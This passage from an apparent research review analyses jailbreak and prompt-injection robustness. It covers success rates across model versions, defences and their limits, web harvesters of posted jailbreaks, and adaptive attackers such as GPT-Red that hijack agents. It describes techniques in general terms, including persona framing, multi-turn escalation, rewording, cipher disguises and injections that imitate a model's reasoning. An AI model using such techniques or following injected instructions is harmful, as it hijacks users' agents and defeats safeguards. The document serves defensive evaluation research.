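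Robustness to TAP and PAP improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then got worse with Fable 5.1. Part of the improvement against TAP came from Fable 5 returning empty replies more often. Among attempts that received a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. This suggests that Fable 5 was hardly better than Opus 4.8 at handling the prompts it answered. An empty reply still protects against misuse, so the success rate across all attempts is the right measure of what an attacker can get.

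The same adjustment makes little difference for PAP, whose success rates become 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did resist persuasion better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 appears to have lost that advantage.

The word "appears" is necessary because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and, for TAP, a different model to guide the search as well. A better attacker could have raised the success rate with no change in the target. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size and notes that running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody had done this. Maple and colleagues warn about the same problem in benchmarks, where a change in the evaluation method can look like a change in robustness.

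Repeat tests therefore involve a trade-off between static suites, whose contents developers can learn, and newly generated attacks, whose strength varies with the model that writes them. A tester can keep one old attacker for comparison over time and add the best current one to measure present risk.

The models' ranking also depends on how many judges must agree. With a threshold of four judges out of five, Fable 5.1 was the least robust of the three models. With a threshold of one, Opus 4.8 was the least robust, at 10.4% compared with 9.9%. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold.

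### How far a patch reaches

*Rapid Response* offers the most direct evidence on how well a patch covers variants of an attack. The researchers tested six attack strategies on three target models that are now old. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, which it used to generate many similar ones. They then tested new attempts with the same strategy, and with a variant that the defence had not been given. For an attack that used a simple cipher, for example, the variant used Morse code.

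The best defence, an input filter trained on the generated examples, reduced the success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for the variants, so the variants kept 16 times as much of their earlier success. Filters that look for patterns in the text also did well on the original strategies but lost more of their effect on the variants. Without the generated examples, the best filter let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

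The variants were not entirely new. One altered PAIR by adding translated words, random characters and misspellings, but another of the six original strategies already used all three, so the filter had probably seen similar text. The experiment also left no strategy out of training entirely, so its results do not extend to unrelated attacks.

*Rapid Response* also checked that the filter did not block many ordinary user questions. A filter could pass that test and still block a harmless question, such as 1 + 1, when it is placed inside a familiar jailbreak.

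Chu and colleagues tested Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that detects jailbreaks, against different types of attack. It reduced the success rate of one community prompt from 41% to zero. It also reduced the success rate of GPTFuzz, which produces variations of known prompts, from 55% to 1%, so it detected more than exact copies. But the success rate of TAP, which does not need a known prompt to start from, fell only from 64% to 59%.

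Takemoto found a similar pattern with a defence that adds a reminder to behave responsibly to every request. The table shows these results beside those for the GPT-3.5 update. The rows come from different experiments, so figures are not comparable across rows. The first row also combines two studies. Its first two figures are means over prompts from Shen and colleagues, while the last is the share of questions on which Takemoto's attack succeeded within 25 tries, as scored by a different judge, so only the direction of change is comparable within that row.

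| Defence | Known prompt or strategy | Variant or new wording | Different kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 update of November 2023 | 67.1% → 10.3% | Up to 38.8% after rewording | Over 80% before and after |
| Prompt-Guard | 41% → 0% | 55% → 1% | 64% → 59% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 51.3% → 35.9% | Not tested | 81.0% → 75.4% |
| *Rapid Response* filter | Reduced by 99.6% | Reduced by 93.6% | Not tested |

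Protection against variants ranged from weak to very good, depending on the defence. When researchers tested a different kind of attack, they found little or no protection.

Two newer papers report broader defences. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a patch, a small set of trained parameters added to a model to improve its overall safety policy. The patch reduced the success rate to zero for PAIR, JailbreakChat templates and a simplified attack that appends optimised text. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) describes a defence against fine-tuning on harmful examples, and reports that the defended model also resisted PAIR, TAP and GCG.

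Neither defence was built around the text of a single jailbreak, which may be why both worked against a wider range of them. An attack success rate of zero is still ambiguous, because a model that refuses anything unusual would also produce that result.

Recent commercial models can also improve against one attack but not another. In Franco's tests, TAP's success on child safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as a sign that targeted repairs work. But the success of PAP, which uses persuasion, rose from 0.1% to 4.6% on the same requests, and the combined rate barely moved, from 5.15% to 5.02%.

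### Blocked text or general safety

The November 2023 update of GPT-3.5 is the clearest case of a blocked text. After the update, plain questions worked as often as before, rewording the jailbreak text restored much of the lost success, and the model refused even a harmless sum. AIM's fall to zero on Llama 3 looks similar because the model still answered 39% of plain questions, but there is no rewording test to confirm it.

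The decline on GPT-3.5 in February 2024 was broader, affecting encodings and translations as well as community prompts, so OpenAI had probably done more than block a list of texts. PAIR still succeeded, however, which suggests that the change did not make the model safer against all attacks.

JailMeter's results fit either explanation. A decline across 11 methods of several types is hard to attribute to one blocked text, but developers could have responded to each method separately by 2026. The near-zero rates for static disguises on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are also hard to interpret without results for harmless requests in the same disguises.

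Evidence that a model is generally safe has to come from newly worded attacks, preferably of several kinds. The best example in these studies is cybersecurity, one of the ten subject areas that Franco tested. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the success rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 18.5% to 0.3% for PAIR, from 11.4% to 0.6% for TAP and from 7.0% to zero for PAP. On Fable 5.1, TAP and PAP succeeded only about 1% of the time, even with a newer attacker.

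A list of blocked texts cannot explain this, because the attacking model wrote new prompts for every request. Anthropic may have trained the models to refuse such requests or added a filter around the models, and either would also protect against unpublished attacks. The protection worked across attack methods, but only for certain subjects. Across the same three models, TAP's success rate on requests about disinformation, propaganda and other political harms rose from 5.4% to 7.3% to 9.7%.

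## Observation of the open web: what is posted and what a harvester collects

Repeat tests start with attacks that someone has already collected. A harvester, a retrieving generator that keeps searching the live web, also has to keep up with new posts. What it finds depends on who posts jailbreaks, where they post them and how long each one stays in use. The most detailed evidence on this comes from 2023.

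### Who posts jailbreaks, and where

In the collection that Shen and colleagues assembled, 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks (79%) did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing prompts for over 100 days, and the most active, on Discord, posted 36 in 250 days.

About nine in ten of their 131 families of similar prompts had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, compared with seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. The family of the original "do anything now" prompt, which tells the model to play a character without rules, spread from January to October 2023 and then stopped, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching it.

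A harvester that selects prompts by popularity will mostly collect those from the large families and may miss the obscure ones, a few of which still worked after the GPT-3.5 update of November 2023.

Jailbreaks also take time to spread between platforms. They appeared on prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later than on Reddit and Discord. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to these websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost the prompts, to avoid detection. A tool that searched only prompt-sharing websites would have dated that family more than three months too late.

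The places where jailbreaks are posted also change. Discord and Reddit supplied most jailbreaks until August 2023, and from September websites supplied more than three quarters. Reddit's main jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 accounts in Shen and colleagues' data. It had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). PiunikaWeb also reported that X would explicitly forbid jailbreaking from January 2026, though the summary in X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

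Some of the displaced Reddit users moved to Discord servers, which outsiders can't easily search. If a harvester found fewer jailbreaks in 2026 than in 2025, this move could be the reason.

### How favourites change

The date of a post doesn't show when people used the jailbreak, so *JailbreaksOverTime* estimates use from votes on the JailbreakChat site. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023, each with the votes for every prompt on that date. They kept 76 prompts that fit in one message and work with any request, and filled the gaps between copies by assuming that votes changed at a steady rate.

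They then simulated ten uses of a jailbreak per day. Each simulated user is equally likely to be a novice, who tends to pick prompts with many votes, or a trend follower, who tends to pick prompts that are gaining votes quickly. If prompt $i$ has $v_i$ net votes and gains $g_i$ per day, the chance that a user picks it is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}$$

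with negative values set to zero. Suppose an old prompt has 900 votes and gains one a day, while a new one has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices choose the old prompt 90% of the time and trend followers choose the new one 90% of the time, so each gets half of the simulated uses.

In the simulated data, one prompt after another grows to dominate and then declines. The researchers plot this for five prompts but don't report how long a prompt typically stays dominant. That duration depends partly on their assumptions, since a larger share of trend followers would make the dominant prompt change faster. The simulation also dates each prompt from its peak in popularity, so it can't be used to measure attack age.

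Shen and colleagues also write that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, by which time they had collected 79 prompts from it. If they are right, most of the later changes were shifts in votes among prompts already on the site, and new jailbreaks were appearing elsewhere.

### What the changes do to a detector

The simulation supplied 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks, and the other 900 came mostly from forum and website posts in Shen and colleagues' public dataset. The researchers added 19,650 harmless messages that people had sent to a chatbot. They trained a detector on the first month of data and ran it unchanged on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

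A second detector was retrained every week, using its own earlier predictions as labels. With both detectors set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless messages, the unchanged one caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining with human labels did no better. But when the detector started with only one week of labelled data instead of a month, retraining on its own predictions did not help.

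*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites this study as evidence that detectors can degrade substantially, while the study's researchers describe the drift as slow. Both descriptions are fair, because the detector missed 27 times as many jailbreaks at the end as at the start but still caught over 94% of jailbreaks.

The 5.5% is a share of simulated uses, and the corresponding share of techniques could be much larger or smaller. The 3,000 simulated uses came from only 76 texts, an average of 39 each, so one popular new prompt could cause many misses while several rare ones would cause very few.

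Weekly retraining worked because newly popular jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The retrained detector did far worse on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that drew a harmful reply and 10% of such prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from human-written ones. These results suggest that new posts from the same forums mostly give a harvester variations on techniques it already has.

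Tests with real dates are still rare. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted public jailbreaks into a stream of other prompts from a chosen point onwards. The monitoring system detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, but the paper says the experiment did not test change over real time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers perform much worse on datasets left out of training, so a change of source can hurt a detector even without a change of date.

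### Tactics in ordinary conversations

Many people try jailbreaks without posting them anywhere. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for tactics in two large logs of conversations between users and chatbots. They had GPT-4 list the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts, then merged entries with similar definitions, which reduced 105,438 entries to 5,688 clusters. The same procedure found 510 clusters in 666 published jailbreak prompts.

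The logs supplied 25 times as many prompts as the published set, so their larger number of clusters does not show that people try ten times as many tactics as they publish. The published set had more clusters per prompt (0.77 compared with 0.34). A fair comparison would count the clusters in 666 prompts drawn at random from the logs. A cluster is also a much smaller unit than a technique. Fifteen common tactics, led by fictional scenarios, appear to account for about three quarters of all the entries.

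Jiang and colleagues tested the prompts only weakly. They kept those that got a harmful reply from a small model with light safety training, so many might fail on a commercial model.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied 2.2 million conversations. They found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary chats, by measures such as vocabulary and predictability, and stayed that way over time. They take this as evidence against an escalating arms race between attackers and developers.

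Their definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. They counted a conversation as an attempt only if the user's messages scored as toxic, and as a success only if the reply did too. A disguised request in polite language would count as an ordinary conversation, although many sophisticated jailbreaks rely on disguise. Their data over time also came from a single log.

### ROGUE, a harvester of the live web

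ROGUE is the clearest example of a tool that harvests jailbreaks as people post them. It began as a hackathon project, and all the figures on its page come from its builder. In the hackathon entry, the builder promises that the tool will try a jailbreak on the customer's chatbot within minutes of its appearance on Reddit.

The tool draws on 19 sources. Four are Reddit forums, four are feeds on X and four are on GitHub. Two are discussion pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and two are sections of arXiv. The other three are a copy of a Discord server, a group of sites that mirror leaked material, and JailbreakChat.

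At least two of these were poor places to look for new attacks. In June 2026 the list still included r/ChatGPTJailbreak, six months after Reddit banned it, and JailbreakChat, which nobody maintained any more. ROGUE has fallback methods for some sources, such as using search engine results when direct access fails, and these may still turn up old posts.

ROGUE chooses its search queries with an epsilon-greedy bandit, a simple learning method that mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something else. Its list has 36 queries, or 39 by another count on the same page. In each harvest, it runs one query chosen at random and the ten that have found the most novel attacks per dollar spent on Bright Data, its web-scraping provider.

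ROGUE then runs each jailbreak it finds against test deployments, each of which combines a model, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a set of tools. A language model judges the replies. The builder reports the attack success rates on these deployments, called breach rates, with 95% confidence intervals.

In June 2026 the page listed 402 attacks, eight deployments and 11,097 judged trials. According to the page, every attack had run at least five times on every deployment, but that would require at least 16,080 trials (402 × 5 × 8). Elsewhere the page describes a panel of five deployments, which would require only 10,050 trials, so many attacks probably never ran on the other three.

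### What "novel attacks per dollar" measures

ROGUE's best query had a yield of 6,000 novel attacks per dollar. The database held 402 attacks in total, so even if this one query had found all of them, it would have spent

$$\frac{402}{6000}\approx \$0.07$$

The 6,000 figure is therefore extrapolated from a few cents of spending. The live searches behind the bandit had begun only on 2 June, a few days after the builder loaded its starting data. The figure also excludes the cost of the model calls that extract, run and judge each attack.

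Judging by its name, the query searches GitHub for the prompt collections of Pliny, the jailbreaker whose prompt was in AutoRedTeamer's starting library. The second-best query, at 2,842 per dollar, seems to search for one published attack. The third, at 2,667, seems to search OpenAI's blog. OpenAI already knows about any attack described there, even if ROGUE has not collected it before.

These results make sense if "novel" means absent from ROGUE's database. A large public collection then has a high yield the first time the tool reads it, because one cheap search returns many prompts the tool has not stored. The yield measures how cheaply the tool collects attacks, not how many it discovers.

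A simple average can also keep favoring a source after it is exhausted. Suppose a query costs 1.5 cents per run and adds 90 new prompts to the store on its first run, then none on the next nine. Its average yield is 90 prompts for 15 cents, or 600 per dollar. Another query at the same cost finds one previously unpublished technique on every run, for a yield of only 67 per dollar. The bandit would rank the first query higher unless it gave recent runs more weight, and the builder doesn't describe doing this.

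ROGUE's list of attacks from the previous 48 hours included a GitHub library of jailbreak commands that is also one of its 19 regular sources. Someone may have updated the library that week, but an entry for a whole library is not a new attack. The list also included individual persona prompts and a method for steering models towards software packages that don't exist. The total of 402 evidently counts single prompts, methods and whole libraries as one entry each.

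Neither ROGUE's page nor the summary of its software on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, explains how the tool removes duplicates. That choice can change a count enormously, as the other collections show:

| Collection | What counts as a duplicate or as one group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Similar text | 1,405 prompts, 131 families |
| *JailbreaksOverTime*, forum and website posts | Matching source and date information | 3,219 prompts reduced to 2,674 |
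| Jiang and colleagues | Similar definition of the tactic | 105,438 entries reduced to 5,688 clusters |
| ROGUE | Not stated | 402 attacks |

Without a stated rule, nobody can tell whether ROGUE's 402 attacks represent 400 techniques or 40, or apply the Good–Turing estimate to them.

### What happened when ROGUE changed the attacks

The builder also tested modified versions of the harvested attacks on five models. One modification presents the attack as coming from a persona, such as a helpful researcher or a compliance officer. Another takes an attack that the model refused and spreads it over three turns of conversation. The third rewords blocked attacks without changing their meaning.

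| Model | Change with a persona | Change from first to third turn | Blocked attacks that worked when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +24 points | +18 points | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 | +15 points | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | +14 points | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 0 | +2 points | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | +1 point | 0% |

The page gives most prominence to the largest change for each modification. For personas, this was a rise from 16% to 40% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old open model. The other four models showed no change. Spreading the attack over several turns had a broader effect, raising the rate by 14 points or more on three of the five models. All five are small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

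The builder interprets the absence of successful reworded attacks as a sign that the defences don't depend on wording. That would be an encouraging change from the GPT-3.5 version that Shen and colleagues retested, where rewording revived many blocked prompts. But the page doesn't include the number of reworded attacks each model received. If it was 20, finding no successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%, and if it was 100, the limit would be about 3%.

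The zero for Llama 3.1 8B is especially hard to interpret. Models give varying replies to the same prompt, so when 16% of attacks succeed against a model, one would expect a few blocked attacks to succeed on a second try even without rewording. The rewording may have removed whatever made the attacks work, or the sample may have been very small. Repeating the blocked attacks unchanged, and checking whether reworded versions of successful attacks still succeed, would help separate these explanations.

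### Private, sold and useless attacks

The private attacks that a harvester misses may use different techniques from public ones. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of which came from experienced red-teamers, 19 used ciphers to disguise inputs and outputs. In Jiang and colleagues' logs, the most common tactics were fictional scenarios and assigned personalities. The 28 jailbreaks are a small, hand-picked set, so they don't show what private attacks are like in general. Still, a tester whose harvester finds mostly role play could learn little about how a model handles ciphers.

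Developers have an advantage because they can observe the attacks people send to their own models, including those nobody has posted. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes one way to identify these attacks. When a model gives a harmful reply, the system replaces the harmful request in the user's message with each of ten other harmful requests in turn. If the replies cover at least five different types of harm, the text surrounding the request is probably a reusable jailbreak.

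Without any training on labelled jailbreaks, this method caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had drawn harmful replies, far more than the retrained detector. An outside tester with a web harvester has no comparable way to observe unpublished attacks.

Other attacks are for sale. 0DIN runs a bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, sets rules for disclosing them, and publishes some. It also offers a threat intelligence feed, and a harvester would see such an attack only on disclosure, perhaps months after developers and the feed's customers did. Shen and colleagues saw people packaging jailbreak prompts with language models and offering them as services. Users of such a service may never see the prompt, in which case a harvester would not either.

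Public sources also contain many posts that aren't usable jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* checked 2,674 posts that the earlier dataset had labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about 900, roughly a third. It rejected 1,036 mainly because they were role-play stories written for one purpose, which may have worked for that purpose but can't be used for other requests. The other rejected posts included harmful requests without any jailbreak, harmless prompts and instructions to the reader.

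Even a real jailbreak may never have worked well. Shen and colleagues found that commenters on jailbreak posts often discussed whether the prompt worked. Some prompts backfired. For example, GPT-3.5 answered a plain request for campaign emails but refused the same request inside a jailbreak that gave the model an unsuitable character to play. Votes offer some guidance, but they combine the experiences of people who tried a prompt on different versions of a model.

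Research papers at least report which models an attack worked on. The testing company Promptfoo compiles a catalogue of attacks from papers and lists the models for each one. For ABJ, one of the attacks in the thirty-attack study, these include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. For a jailbreak posted on a forum, the natural positive control is the model its author was using, but companies eventually withdraw old versions of commercial models, and then nobody outside the company can check whether the jailbreak ever worked.

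## Head-to-head comparisons with attackers that adapt or invent

A harvester can only test a model with attacks that people have posted. Researchers can measure what such a test misses by running known attacks and a stronger attacker against the same target and comparing the success rates. Most such studies concern prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it.

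Hijacking is easier to judge than jailbreaking, because the test environment records whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. It is also harder to defend against, because the agent must ignore that instruction and still finish the user's task, while a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse. The gaps below may therefore not be exactly the same size for jailbreaks.

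### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed lists of attacks or on general attack programs with small budgets. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

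For each defence, the team picked the attack methods it thought most likely to work. One follows the model's gradients. Another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to success. A third has a language model keep rewriting the best attempts so far. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences were tested on jailbreaks using harmful requests from HarmBench. One adds optimised protective text to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model against harmful outputs, and the attack on it succeeded every time.

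The hijacking results allow a closer comparison. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks, for one static attack that comes with the benchmark and for the rewriting search, which could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
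| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it could not show which defences helped, or even that the model needed one. It sometimes worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it ranked the defences in roughly the same order as the search did. But its success rates there were far too low, and it gave PIGuard and MELON the same perfect score although the search beat MELON much more often than PIGuard. A known attack that sometimes succeeds can therefore be useful for comparing defences, even when it badly understates the danger.

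PIGuard did relatively well, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% with no defence to 39%, and an agent that does less is harder to hijack.

The search used published techniques, namely encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises, and kept adjusting them until one worked. Nasr and colleagues write that, at a glance, they saw no completely new strategy among its attacks. In the scenarios it broke, the search needed a median of 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. *Claudini* reports a similar result for attack algorithms, where most of the progress came from recombining published methods.

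So a retrieving generator could hold every technique it needs in its library and still have a success rate of zero if it runs each one as a single fixed text, without feedback from the target.

The attackers did have access that an outsider might lack. Against the filters, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Still, knowledge of the defence seems to matter less than one might expect. MELON relies partly on a hidden prompt that the attacker is assumed not to know, yet on Llama 3.3 70B the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, compared with 95% with full knowledge of it.

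People did better still as a group. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares the best of up to several hundred people with one run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75%, or roughly two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

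### The US government test

A US government test with a cleaner design found a gap of similar size. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but at the time it was among the most resistant to hijacking.

The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

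The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which include banking and travel, so they exploited a general weakness in the model.

The October version resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. A tester who used only those attacks would have reported a real improvement and missed the weakness. CAISI doesn't give the new attacks' success rate on the earlier version, so it isn't clear whether the model had become safer in general or only against known attacks.

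Repeating an attack also helped, but less. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Some of the attacks must therefore have failed consistently, and a tester who only repeats known attacks will reach a limit that a new attack may get past.

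### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

Developers can also train a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, mainly to find prompt injections. It learned by self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

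OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The paper also reports results for GPT-5.5 with ordinary prompting. When it had to write a single attack without trying it first, it did about as well as the humans. When it could test attacks on the target and revise them, it did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from practising on the target rather than from its special training. The training seems to matter most on hard problems. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easier ones, and then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued.

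Nasr and colleagues found that humans beat the automated attacker, while Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found the reverse. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is probably stronger than the one Nasr and colleagues tested, but the two studies also counted human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in a large crowd succeeded. Wallace and colleagues started with scenarios that each included a human-written attack, removed that attack and had a model write a replacement. They therefore appear to have compared one human attack per scenario with the result of many attempts by a machine. The 13% does not estimate what a determined group of people could do.

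Wallace and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try, but they give no examples and did not measure how often this happens. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks of content rules. Its results are therefore much better evidence about hijacking than about the jailbreaks that most retrieving generators collect.

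An early version of GPT-Red appears to have invented a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues believe the attack was new when they found it, although another team discovered it independently at about the same time. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had trained with GPT-Red's help.

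OpenAI published this attack in July 2026, after training its newest model to resist it. A retrieving generator could not have found the attack in OpenAI's work any earlier. The generator would have retrieved an attack that still worked on older models but revealed little about the newest one.

Publishers can also hold back the attacks that work best. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, released 95 attacks that had succeeded against an open-weight Qwen model. It considered them safe to publish because none had transferred to a closed-weight model. It privately gave developers the attacks on their own models. Adding the public set to a generator's library would only raise the closed models' measured robustness.

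### Three measurements of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attacks can change the result for a single model:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in similar scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole datasets, held out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

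The problem looks solved on the replayed attacks but not on the held-out tests. Neither is a neutral measure. The researchers chose some of the held-out attacks for their exceptional strength, and scoring errors make a perfect result impossible on some tests.

The middle figure also needs care because GPT-Red generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training. An attacker that invents its own attacks can become outdated too, once the developer has trained on them.

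### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Attackers that invent attacks can also repeat themselves. In an account of its earlier research, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teamers often reuse known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. Wallace and colleagues found in early self-play experiments that an attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

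*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this repetition affects a model trained on the attacks. The researchers ran two existing reinforcement learning tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks and collected every attack that worked. Against the small open model Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer produced 4,282 working attacks and PISmith produced 7,132. PISmith also broke 69% of the tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer.

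He and colleagues then trained copies of the model to resist each set and tested them on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither set contained. They report the success rate of whichever attack did best. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and with a third tool of their own, PIPETTE-Red. The table covers defences trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct behaviour.

| Model and defence training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
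|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger set produced the less robust model in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. With only 40 tasks, however, each task is worth 2.5 points. Three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The largest, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 tasks against 11. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

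$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525+0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx 10.6\text{ points}$$

so the 20-point gap is a little under two standard errors. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks mean better training, but it is weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse than RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think reworded duplicates are part of the explanation. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it in the text. An attacker can satisfy this measure by rephrasing or adding irrelevant sentences while using the same trick. A model that trains on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that one.

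To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate published set. If a tool kept finding useful strategies, its score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine measurements, even as it found more working attacks.

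PIPETTE-Red uses the same score as part of its reward. With $E$ as the score for a new attack, measured against the strategies already found, the extra reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-E & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

An attack gets no extra credit if known strategies fully explain it, even if its wording is original. The tool's coverage score reached about 0.6, and models trained on its attacks were the most robust in all four rows.

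PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks on Qwen3 4B (8,299), so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But the three sets differ in size and sampling as well as variety, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement. He and colleagues say they have not shown that low variety is the only cause.

The same caution applies to counts of attacks in a test. Suppose 7,132 attacks used 20 strategies equally often, and outcomes within a strategy had a correlation of 0.3. By Kaur's formula for grouped attempts, the attacks would provide about as much information as 66 independent tests. This is true whether a program invented the duplicates or found them as reposts on forums.

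### What the static tests missed in PIPETTE

He and colleagues also compared complete defences, and here the difference between known and adaptive attacks is clearer. SecOPD is an earlier defence that trains the model to act as if the injected text were absent. On the open model Qwen3.6 27B, the success rates were:

| Defence | Five static attacks, average | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
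| None | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The static attacks showed no clear difference between the two defences. The genetic search, the method Nasr and colleagues used, hijacked the SecOPD model in 12 of 40 tasks and the PIPETTE model in two. That difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance despite the small sample.

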